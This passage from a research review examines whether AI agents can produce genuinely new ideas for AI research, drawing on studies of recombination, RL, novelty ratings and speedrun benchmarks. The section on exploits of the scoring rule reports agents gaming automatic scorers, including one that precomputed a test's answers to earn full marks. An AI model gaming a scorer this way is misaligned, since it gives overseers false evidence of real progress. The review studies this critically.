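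An agent may find it harder to recognise such an idea than to have it. An innovation that helps at large scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment, and Gundlach and colleagues think some might even make small models worse. A research agent that tried thousands of ideas on tiny models and kept only the best performers would discard such innovations. Human researchers have the same problem, but a few were confident enough in attention to build a whole translation system from it.

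These results depend on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, fewer than a speedrun model, and the 352-fold figure is sensitive to how quickly LSTMs would have improved with size. Researchers have also spent far less effort on scaling LSTMs well than on transformers. The analysis stops at 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major source of progress, and its total falls short of an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. Better data and many small innovations could fill part of that gap, which would make the gains less concentrated.

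### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty, both at METR, propose a simple model of what happens if agents find only the easier improvements. They compare an algorithm to an apple tree and each possible improvement to an apple. People can reach any apple, given enough time. Robots are cheaper and faster but can reach only the share λ that hangs lowest. The share of apples left on the tree is

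λ exp(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) exp(−r_H x_H)

where x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples and work alone. If r_A x_A is 3, they pick about 57% of all the apples on the tree. Doubling the spending on agents adds less than 3 percentage points, because hardly any apples are left within their reach. People who had picked 63% of the apples would reach 86% by doubling their effort. So even when one agent picks as many apples as one person, two agents pick fewer than two people.

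The model also gives the best time for a lab to stop spending on agents and go back to paying people:

x_A = (1/r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ) r_H)]

If agents can reach 60% of the apples and find them ten times as fast as people for the same money, the lab should switch from agents to people when the agents have picked about 93% of the apples they can reach.

On this account, each new generation of models gives research a one-time boost, after which progress returns to its old pace until a more capable generation arrives. Many other theories of AI research predict a lasting acceleration. In the spring of 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimated that agents could improve a leading algorithm by as much as a person could in about a week, or a month on a looser reading of the evidence. Running the agent again would not add another week's worth of improvement.

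They cite several benchmarks on which agents made code faster without finding new algorithms. In one case, an agent sped up a calculation on networks 142-fold by replacing ordinary Python code with calls to a fast mathematics library. They expect agents to struggle more with pre-training than with improving prompts, because testing a pre-training idea at full scale is slow and expensive, while agents can try many versions of a prompt cheaply.

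If agents can find only the easier improvements, Clark's forecast for 2028 depends on how many improvements are just beyond their current ability. An agent that improves the next model also enables the next agent to find harder improvements. Cunningham and Shetty measure an agent's ability by how long the tasks it can do would take a person. By their calculation, improvement could continue without people only if each doubling of that length improved the next generation enough to cause more than one further doubling. This could happen without any single deep improvement if there are many to find at the next level of difficulty, but progress would stall if there are few.

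The model's main weakness is that its tree never grows. Weitzman showed that every new idea creates new pairs to try, and the speedrun seems to work this way too, since people could tune Muon only after someone had invented it. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that human discoveries open up new work for agents, but they leave this out of the equation, so the model underestimates what agents can do. They also leave out the limited supply of chips for experiments, which probably makes the model overestimate it.

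### Faster progress at Anthropic

By late 2026 there was evidence that AI was speeding up research inside a frontier lab. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The researchers spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 of its staff. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other labs' models.

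METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for its work but receives access to models from the companies it evaluates.

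Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Growth in training compute also improves models, so research has to speed up by more than a factor of 2, perhaps 2 to 3, to double overall progress. Research needs both labour and chips for experiments. If the two are equally important and the chips don't increase, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra then allows for ideas becoming harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and arrives at about 10 times. Anthropic staff informally reported about 12.

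The assumption about chips matters a lot. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more computing power for experiments. He uses a model in which

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If labour and chips both double, progress doubles, but doubling labour alone would multiply it by only 1.46. After accounting for the additional chips, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because the chips that run experiments are a separate expense from those that train the final model.

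Even if METR's 80% figure is right, it doesn't show what kind of idea caused the acceleration. Suppose Anthropic's researchers have ten promising ideas a month but can test only two, because the code takes so long to write. If agents write the code, the researchers can test all ten, and progress speeds up even though every idea came from a person. Progress would also speed up if agents imported known methods, as contributors did early in the speedrun, or invented successors to Muon. METR's published estimate uses an index of benchmark scores, which could rise equally fast in all three cases.

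Steady progress could mean that agents are having deeper ideas, or that new models and human discoveries keep bringing more easy discoveries within their reach. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Agents limited to easy discoveries should soon run out of them, but Cunningham and Shetty had expected overall progress to look smooth even if their model was right, because companies release new models so often and people keep making discoveries that agents can build on.

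If researchers get through their work ten times as fast, by Cotra's figure, then Amdahl's law implies that the tasks AI has not sped up took at most a tenth of their time before. Epoch AI's interviewees spent so little of a project on hypotheses and planning that, even within this limit, people at Anthropic could still be choosing nearly all the ideas.

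## How far models move from what they have learned

Faster progress at a lab is weak evidence of how far models get beyond what people taught them, but researchers have measured this more directly. Some have tested whether training gives a model abilities it didn't have before. Others have had models propose thousands of research ideas and compared these with published papers.

### Combinations missing from the training text

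If a model only repeats what it has read, it should fail when asked for a combination that isn't in its training text. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) built the *Skill-Mix* test on this principle. They listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 topics that people seldom write about, such as duelling. For each prompt, they picked k skills and one topic at random and asked the model to use all the skills in a few sentences on that topic.

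In one example, GPT-4 had to write about duelling and include self-serving bias, a metaphor, a statistical syllogism and everyday physics. The duellist in its answer was as sure of victory as of an object falling to the ground, and would blame any defeat on an uneven battlefield. Yu and colleagues took the four-skill test too, and needed more than seven minutes per answer.

The number of possible prompts grows very fast. There are

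100! / (5! × 95!) = 75,287,520

ways to choose 5 skills from 100, and about 7.5 billion prompts once each set can go with any of 100 topics. But training text is also enormous, so Yu and colleagues estimated how often a given combination would turn up in RedPajama, a public collection of training text:

expected number of examples = p_sᵏ × p_t × L

Here p_s is the share of the text that uses a typical skill (at most 0.0144), p_t is the share on a typical topic (at most 0.0022), and L is the number of sentences (at most 50 billion). At most about 7% of the five-skill combinations appear in the collection, and at most about 0.1% of the six-skill combinations do.

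Under the harshest scoring, which left out common skills and gave no credit for a skill the model mentioned by name, GPT-4 got full marks on 12% of the five-skill prompts and 8% of the six-skill prompts. Even if GPT-4 had copied every combination it could, about 5 in 12 of its five-skill successes and nearly all of its six-skill successes would have been new.

The formula assumes that skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed GPT-4's training text, which may be much larger than RedPajama. If the text were twice as large, the five-skill result would prove nothing, but the six-skill result would hold even if the text were fifty times as large.

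So there is good evidence that in 2023 models could already go beyond the combinations in their training data. However, the examiners chose the skills, and the sentences only had to make sense. The test didn't measure whether models could pick the few combinations worth having, which Poincaré considered the essence of invention.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

Developers have since come to rely much more on reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches models new solutions or only makes them produce solutions they could already reach more often.

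They usually test this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. To estimate it, they collect n answers, where n is at least k, and count the correct ones, c. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the collection are all wrong. If 2 of 256 answers are correct, pass@1 is only 0.8%, but pass@128 is 75%. A small k therefore measures what a model does reliably, and a large k measures what it can do occasionally.

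In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and visual problems. The table shows results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on competition mathematics problems it had not trained on.

| Training steps | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
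|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's reliability but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve at all. The same happened with other models and subjects. Given many attempts at the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics contest, the original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the original had also solved.

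A model can guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For most of these problems, the reasoning was valid for at least one correct answer. The original model also gave a high probability to the trained model's answers, although they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that the original model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

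Nvidia researchers reached a different conclusion that year in *ProRL*. After they trained a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider mix of tasks, it solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. Yue and colleagues had left open whether longer training would change their result, so the two studies don't strictly contradict each other.

The dispute is partly about what counts as having an ability. A model that gives every text some probability would eventually write any solution, so with enough attempts no solution would count as new. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that 128 or 1,024 attempts are feasible. That is true for contest problems, because a program can check the answers with little computation. Where each attempt is a training run that takes a lot of computation, reinforcement learning could make a discovery practical even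 if the original model could in principle have made it.

The lost problems are more worrying for research, because the model loses unusual approaches first, and other researchers are least likely to have tried those. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar showed mathematically how rewarding correct answers can eliminate a less common solution, and the falling figures in the last column may be an example of this.

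### Learning to combine skills

A model might also gain a new ability by learning to combine two it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with functions that transform strings of letters. Suppose g doubles every letter and f reverses the string. A model that has learned each separately must then work out f(g(cat)), which is "ttaacc". Because the researchers define the functions, they know exactly which ones the model has practised and which combinations it has never seen.

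Yuan and colleagues found that during reinforcement learning, models acquire new skills by combining old ones. They presented this as a reply to the pessimism that pass@k results had caused.

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora studied which combinations a model learns, using Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5, 7 and 9, for instance, (3 + 5) × (9 − 7) makes 16. This solution is balanced because each half is a separate calculation. In 3 + (5 × (9 − 7)), which makes 13, each step is nested inside another. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had seen in training, as well as new solution shapes. But they learned balanced shapes first and remained unreliable on solutions nested to the right, like the second example.

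Studies from 2026 mostly confirm that reinforcement learning can teach models to combine what they have learned, and help explain why it sometimes fails. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next problem. If the model had first seen some worked examples of two-problem chains, reinforcement learning taught it to solve chains of three to five. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each problem separately. The paper notes that this result is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' finding.

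*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* comes closer to settling the argument over pass@k because it controlled all of its model's training data. The study trained a small model from scratch on chains of rules for rewriting symbols, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model learned to solve problems that it had rarely solved before this second stage, even with many more attempts. The original training text already contained chains, which may be why this worked when some of the experiments in *Select and Improve* did not.

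The same effect appears in ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of existing problems, joined so that solving the second required the answer to the first, and then tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters got 69% right after this training, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%. According to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

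These experiments suggest that a model's skill at recombination depends on training and that developers can improve it, whereas people on both sides of the wider dispute tend to take that skill for granted. In every experiment, though, the problem specifies what to combine.

### Dropping a familiar method

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built *OMEGA*, a mathematics benchmark based on Boden's three kinds of creativity. They wrote 40 programs that generate problems, each requiring a particular method, so they could control what a model practised before the test. They then trained models from the Qwen family.

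| Kind | Practice | Test | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Counting rectangles in an octagon | Counting rectangles in a 12-sided figure | Notable |
| Compositional | Finding common factors of whole numbers; finding roots of polynomials | Finding common factors of polynomials | Limited |
| Transformative | Counting words by listing cases | Counting words when there are too many cases to list | Little or none |

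In the transformative example, the model has n − 1 copies each of three letters and must count the words of length n. Counting case by case soon becomes impractical as n grows. A much quicker method is to count all 3ⁿ possible words and subtract the three that repeat one letter n times. For five-letter words, this gives 243 − 3 = 240.

Sun and colleagues also tested the leading models of the time, whose scores fell almost to zero as problems became more complex. These models often found the right solution early, then checked it at length and sometimes abandoned it.

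The poor result on composition fits the 2026 studies well. Sun and colleagues had trained each skill in isolation, the condition under which models in *Select and Improve* failed to learn to combine skills. Sun and colleagues also warned that extra training data might patch such failures while hiding a deeper weakness. The gains in *Composition-RL* seem to be more than a patch of that kind, because they carried over to longer chains than the models had trained on.

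The transformative result is harder to interpret. Counting everything and subtracting the exceptions is a standard textbook method, so a model that switches to it isn't changing the rules of mathematics in Boden's sense. The test measures whether a model will drop a method that has just earned it many rewards. The result is a useful warning for labs that train models heavily on set problems, but weak evidence that models can't transform a field. The models tested are also from 2025, and AI has since proved theorems far harder than anything in the benchmark.

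### How close AI ideas stay to existing papers

When a model proposes its own research, it selects which parts to combine. Tang and Yang's *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, which found a new research question in only about a tenth of AI ideas, also measured how far those ideas were from earlier papers. The study covers 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, generated by five agent designs running on five language models.

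Each agent received the titles and abstracts of five related papers and instructions to propose something novel. Most of the agents could also search for other papers published by that date. Tang and Yang then had a language model reduce every AI idea and every human paper to its research question and methods. They turned these summaries into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces from text. Texts with similar content usually get similar lists.

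The distance between two embeddings is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. When every arrow has length 1, the cosine is just the product eᵢ · eⱼ. Tang and Yang used this in two ways:

concentration: the average of 1 − eᵢ · eⱼ over all pairs of ideas in a research area

distance from the starting papers: 1 − e · c

where c is the average direction of the five starting papers. A low average between pairs means that the ideas are crowded together. For the other two measures, they checked how many of the following year's most common keywords the ideas covered, and how often other researchers had cited the 20 human papers nearest to each idea.

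| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of next year's common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

AI ideas were more alike than human papers, stayed closer to their starting point, anticipated less of the next year's research and were in less cited areas. The main exception was mathematics, where AI ideas were as varied as human papers and about as close to well-cited work.

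The gap in distance may come partly from the choice of comparison. The human papers only had to cite one of the five starting papers, and researchers often cite a paper for a minor reason while working on something else. The agents were given all five papers and were supposed to build on them. The human papers also came from many people with different training, while each set of AI ideas came from a few models. A fairer test would be to give human researchers the same five abstracts and ask each for an idea on the spot.

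Four of the five models were also small, open models with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, accounted for only 2,400 of about 233,000 runs. Its ideas were in areas as well cited as those of human papers, which suggests that better models may close the gap in citations, but its ideas were also more alike than any other model's.

### What distance can show about novelty

The distance between the embeddings of a model's ideas is good evidence of how much the model repeats itself. If one model's ideas are closer together than another's, and the researchers have put them all in the same format, the first model's ideas are probably less varied. Inferring novelty or value from distance is much harder.

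An agent can move far from existing papers by proposing something that nobody has a reason to do, as Tang and Yang's own figures illustrate. The simplest agent, which made a single request to a model and couldn't search for papers, stayed closest to the starting papers, at a distance of 0.265. Yet its ideas covered 33% of the next year's common keywords, more than any other agent's. Agent Laboratory, in which two AI roles discuss a plan, moved furthest, at 0.382, but covered only 25%. Among the language models, the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, moved furthest from the starting papers and had the lowest citation score.

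An important idea, such as Kekulé's, can also be very close to an old one. "Benzene is a chain of carbon atoms" and "benzene is a ring of carbon atoms" share almost every word and answer the same question, so an embedding would probably place them close together. An embedding mainly captures what a text is about, and a transformation can change one assumption without changing the subject.

How new an idea appears also depends on which papers it is compared with. Tang and Yang found that 90.4% of AI ideas contained a method missing from the five starting papers, but this would include methods that everyone in a neighbouring field uses. By the standards of the speedrun analysis, many of these methods would count as imported rather than invented.

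### Expert ratings before and after the experiment

Experts can judge what embeddings miss, such as whether a small change matters. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked more than 100 language processing researchers to write or rate research ideas. The 79 who rated ideas did not know which came from researchers and which from an AI system. According to the essay *The Novelty Problem*, AI ideas scored 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and human ideas 4.84, while human ideas did slightly better on feasibility.

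To get those ideas, the system generated 4,000 per topic and discarded all but about 200 as duplicates. The share of duplicates kept rising as it generated more. A lab can't make up for poor ideas by asking for more if 95% of the extra ones are repeats.

In 2025 the same three researchers published a follow-up in which 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out the ideas and writing papers about them. Other experts then rated the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the AI ideas fell by 1.0 point for novelty, 1.8 for excitement and 1.9 for effectiveness, while scores for the human ideas changed by less than 0.1 on each. The human ideas now scored higher on many of the measures.

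It makes sense for effectiveness scores to fall when an experiment fails. The fall in novelty scores is more surprising, because testing an idea doesn't make it less novel. *The Novelty Problem* concludes that the first set of reviewers had been rating unfamiliarity rather than novelty. Alternatively, the scores may have fallen because a finished paper has to spell out its method and compare it with earlier ones, which makes the resemblance easier to see. Under either explanation, how novel a proposal seems is a poor guide to how novel the finished work will be judged.

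The AI system in these studies used a model from 2024. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) ran an agent based on that system with GPT-5.4, alongside the part of The AI Scientist that proposes ideas. AI judges gave the first agent 7.2 out of 10 for originality and 4.4 for feasibility, and gave The AI Scientist 4.7 and 7.9. So newer models still seem to trade originality against feasibility, depending on how developers prompt them. But the judges' originality scores correlated only modestly with those of human experts (under 0.4), and nobody appears to have repeated the full follow-up with 2026 models.

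### Borrowing without credit

Reviewers may also think an idea is new because they don't know the paper it came from. Gupta and Pruthi tested this in *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025) by asking 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research proposals and papers. The experts concluded that 24% of these documents paraphrased an existing method or borrowed heavily from one, without credit. Reviewers in an ordinary study have no reason to search this hard, so some of the ideas they rate as highly novel may be copied.

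Copying is hard to detect automatically when the wording changes. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model disguise published papers as new proposals. The most thorough disguises had a different theoretical starting point, and no more than 2% of the six-word sequences in any disguise came from the original. Liu and colleagues then put the original papers in a small library and tested the novelty checks that research agents use.

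The existing checks that caught the most copies also tended to reject the most ideas that really were new. Liu and colleagues did better with a check that splits each proposal into separate claims and compares each claim with earlier work. It caught 97% of the copies and wrongly rejected only 1.5% of the new ideas. However, the check had a library of only about 20 papers, and in the real literature it would first have to find the right paper among millions.

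For this test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 3,000 proposals based on 30 recent papers. Another model looked for contributions that matched work published after March 2026 but nothing earlier. It found such contributions in 407 proposals, or about 14%. Sonnet's training data ended in January, so it couldn't have included the later papers. The second model compared each proposal with only the eight nearest papers from each period, so it may have missed some earlier sources. Even so, this is fairly strong evidence that models propose some new ideas that researchers consider worth pursuing.

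### Steering models towards unusual combinations

Those 407 proposals matched work that people published soon afterwards, so the field would have had the ideas anyway. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) looks for ideas that make sense but that no existing group of researchers is likely to have.

They worked from 16,068 papers about language models:

1. A language model breaks each paper into short statements of its methods. A program then groups similar statements from different papers into 273 "idea atoms".
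2. One small network learns which atoms tend to appear together in a paper. Its score for a set of atoms, S, is the set's coherence.
3. Another network learns which atoms tend to belong to the same researcher. It scores how close S is to the past work of the best-matched researchers. The negative of that score is the set's unavailability.
4. The system ranks every combination of three atoms by

   F(S) = (1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability

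   after putting both scores on the same scale.
5. A language model writes the best combinations up as research proposals.

The 273 atoms form 3,353,896 combinations of three, and the networks can rank them all in under 15 minutes. At β = 0 the system picks the combinations that look most like existing papers, and at β = 1 it picks those that researchers are least likely to think of, whether or not they make sense. Artiles and colleagues set β to 0.7 and kept the top 300.

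Artiles and colleagues compared their system's combinations with those that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same list of atoms. When Claude made each of its 300 choices separately, they were only as varied as about 57 completely different ideas. When it chose all 300 together and could see what it had already picked, the figure rose to 198. Artiles and colleagues' system reached 225. Much of the repetition in AI ideas therefore comes from asking the same model the same question many times, and developers can reduce it by showing the model its earlier answers.

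Random combinations were the most varied, at 250, but variety is easy to get if quality doesn't matter, so ten experts rated ten ideas from each method. Artiles and colleagues' ideas and Claude's tied for overall quality at 4.03, random combinations got 3.75 and Gemini's got 3.68. With so few ratings, the differences could easily be chance. Still, random combinations did surprisingly well to come out about level with Gemini's. Claude had written up every method's combinations, and it may have made sense of three arbitrary atoms well enough to hide most of the difference between good and bad choices. Two of the paper's contributors co-founded a company that sells research-discovery tools.

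In a further experiment, an AI system developed and tested each idea. Two of Claude's ten original ideas concerned interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, but by the final reports, eight did. None of Artiles and colleagues' ideas drifted in this way. An agent can evidently start with an unusual idea and lose it during the research, so measuring how far a proposal is from familiar work may overstate how far the finished research will be.

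Yu, Zou and colleagues built an agent that could apply four formal operations to a map of the literature, such as linking two unconnected ideas through a new one, or carrying a relationship over from one pair of ideas to another. The agent's ideas were more novel than those produced by a single prompt. But when the researchers tested the system with parts removed, the formal operations showed no consistent benefit over letting the model revise its ideas freely. Explicit instructions for how to combine ideas seem to add little to what these models already do.

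Artiles and colleagues also checked their scores against what researchers did next. They rebuilt the system using only papers from before 2025, which gave 191 atoms and 1,143,135 possible combinations of three, and took the 10,000 it ranked highest. Papers from 2025 contained 2,424 of the possible combinations. With β at 0, the list included 762 of those, 36 times as many as a random list would. Most of the 762 had already appeared in an earlier paper. Of the 1,411 combinations that first appeared in 2025, the list included 29, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Raising β to 0.4 increased this to 40, but at 0.9 the list included no combinations from 2025 papers, new or old.

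A year may be too short for the least available ideas to appear, since by definition few people are in a position to have them. The test also does not cover new atoms. Artiles and colleagues acknowledge that their system can only recombine concepts already in the literature, and they described the 2025 papers using atoms from earlier years. If a paper introduced a concept that matched none of those atoms, that concept was left out of the combinations the system had to predict.

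## What agents invent when given a score to improve

Research ideas are easier to judge after a test, and an agent with a score to improve can run the tests itself. In 2026 several groups gave agents a target and let them choose the method. An agent that could invent a better method would have scored higher by doing so.

### Three novel solutions out of 252

In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models 36 tasks, such as speeding up a search engine or training a model to solve visual maths problems. Each task came with a working but deliberately poor program, an automatic scorer and a time limit of 2 to 12 hours. Every model attempted every task three times, and Li and colleagues examined each model's best attempt at each task, a total of 252 solutions.

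Claude Opus 4.8 compared each solution's final code with the starting code, read the agent's notes and put the solution into one of eight categories. It was told to choose a category other than "novel" if in doubt. People then reviewed every solution that Claude had labelled "novel".

| Kind of solution | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Several known techniques stacked together | 111 | 44.0% |
| An exploit of the scoring rule | 16 | 6.3% |
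| A novel approach | 3 | 1.2% |
| Anything else, such as tuning settings or using one textbook algorithm | 122 | 48.4% |

Three solutions kept the label:

- GLM-5.2 designed a circuit that compares two numbers without any spare bits for intermediate results. It combined a gate that swaps two bits when a third is 1 with a standard way of writing logical functions.
- Kimi K2.7 Code had to predict the next frame of a video. It estimated how each part of the picture was moving, shifted the previous frame to match and corrected what remained.
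- LongCat 2.0 had to ruin an image-recognition network by flipping as few bits in its weights as possible. The standard method ranks bits by how strongly they affect the network's error. LongCat found a few bits in the layers that rescale the network's signals, where a small change spoils everything that follows.

Li and colleagues call these solutions reframings because none introduced a new technical primitive. Video compression, for example, has relied for decades on shifting earlier frames. In each case, the agent used familiar parts in a way the standard approach to the task doesn't suggest. The transformer also used familiar parts in a nonstandard way, so the lack of new primitives doesn't make these solutions minor.

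The label "novel" doesn't separate invention from recombination. Li and colleagues also applied it to solutions that brought in a technique from another field, which is recombination by most definitions. They measured how often an agent does something a competent specialist wouldn't expect, and found that this is very rare.

Even the count of three may be too high. As an example of a novel reframing, the instructions to Claude described turning an attack that flips bits into a search for the weight whose removal makes the network collapse. This is so close to LongCat's solution that it gave Claude a strong hint.

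However, we don't know how novel people's solutions to the same tasks would have been. An engineer with a few hours to speed up a search engine would also use textbook methods, because they work. Li and colleagues had an expert's solution to every task but didn't report how many of those solutions would count as novel. METR found inventions in a third of the later speedrun records, but it used a looser definition of invention, and the contestants had no time limit.

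Two smaller studies support the same conclusion. *ArchEval v0.5* (2026), a test of computer design, found one new mechanism in 72 submissions, and that mechanism made the design worse. In *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction* (2026), an agent implemented and tuned 26 methods for turning X-ray measurements into images but proposed no new principle. It also built a very compact program by recombining known methods, but a person had suggested the combination.

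### Exploits of the scoring rule

When agents in Li and colleagues' study departed from standard techniques, they exploited the scorer about five times as often as they found a novel approach. GPT-5.5 produced half of the 16 exploits.

One task was to count the single-letter edits needed to turn one string into another, for a million pairs of strings, as fast as possible. Claude worked out how the test generated its random strings and wrote a program that recreated the pairs and stored the answers before timing began, then looked them up during the timed part. The program got full marks but would be useless for any other strings.

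Li and colleagues never count an exploit as novel, however clever it is. This is the right rule for measuring research, since an exploit doesn't help anyone compare strings faster. But exploits are evidence against the van der Schaar Lab's view that agents treat the definition of a task as settled. To find a loophole, an agent has to notice that the score measures something other than what its designers wanted. Researchers who criticise a bad benchmark notice the same thing, but they also propose a better one.

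### Two weeks on the NanoGPT speedrun

In May 2026 Prime Intellect, a company that trains models, let agents work on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that allows changes only to the optimizer and a few related settings. The score is the number of training steps a small model needs to reach a target. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 training runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 over two weeks. Claude reached 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990.

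Most of the ideas in Claude's solution came from people. The solution relied on Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a contestant had recently published, and used SOAP, another existing optimizer, for some layers. Claude added tuned learning rates and limits on how fast weights could change. It found Contra-Muon only because Prime Intellect had to restart the agent when it stopped working, and it then checked the latest human submissions. Claude later saved about 20 steps, a third of its lead over the human record, by removing harmful components.

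The agents were also slow to try some obvious variations. Two other variants of Muon, NorMuon and MuonEq, rescale the table of proposed weight changes. NorMuon does this after the step that evens out the strengths of those changes, and MuonEq does it before. GPT-5.5 tested them about 74 hours apart.

Prime Intellect also tried requiring every idea to pass a novelty check. The agents proposed a wide range of ideas, but none improved on the baseline. Prime Intellect concluded that agents are very good at tuning and stacking methods but need new human records to keep improving.

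People have plenty of failed ideas too. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that two of the speedrun's most active contributors spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. We should therefore expect most of the agents' new ideas to fail, but the fact that all of them did is more informative.

### The speedrun without human submissions

Prime Intellect suspected that the agents had few ideas of their own because they paid too much attention to human submissions. In August it repeated the experiment with 18 models and no internet access. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs, some lasting eight days. Each agent started from a program that needed 3,290 steps and was told only that a better method existed. The best human submission by then needed 2,600.

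| Model | Best result (steps) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% |

GPT-5.5 had reached about 2,950 steps in May, when it could read human submissions. It also had much more time then, so access to the submissions doesn't explain the whole difference, but it probably explains a lot of it.

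None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The winning changes resembled published ones, such as keeping the learning rate high for longer or averaging the weights near the end of training. Almost every model found the same ideas, and the stronger models got larger improvements from them.

Much of this depended on how the models handled noise. The same program gives slightly different results each time, so a small improvement can look like luck. Weaker models often rejected an idea after one bad result, and Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful one because of bugs in its code. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and returned to rejected ideas when the rest of the program had changed. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that made training worse separately but better together. A search that kept only changes that helped individually would have missed those pairs, much as Lehman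 and Stanley's goal-seeking robots missed the way out of the maze.

Agents often misread their results. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined the records of eight agent runs on the speedrun. Only 16% of the results that agents took for improvements really beat the run's previous best, yet the agents built later experiments on 91% of these supposed improvements.

Fable 5's result is good evidence that recombination is enough, at least for this kind of work. The model used ideas similar to published ones to close most of a gap that people had opened. However, it may have learned some of the contestants' ideas in training, since training cutoffs differ between models. Prime Intellect also continued only the most promising run of each model, and two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day. Prime Intellect doesn't know whether the lack of new methods reflects a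 limit of the models or the nature of the speedrun.

### What the same progress costs people

METR (2026) compared agents with people on the main speedrun, where the score is training time. It estimated that each further 1% speedup takes people about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour. It then had agents start from a record that people set in March 2026.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR remeasured their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. METR expresses these as an "expenditure horizon", the budget people would have needed to achieve the same improvement as the agent. The estimates ranged from $0 to about $3,000. At $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, $3,000 corresponds to a speedup of about 1.2%.

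The human figure is very uncertain and covers only labour, whereas experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. But METR doesn't think cheaper experiments would make much difference, because the agents' progress levelled off.

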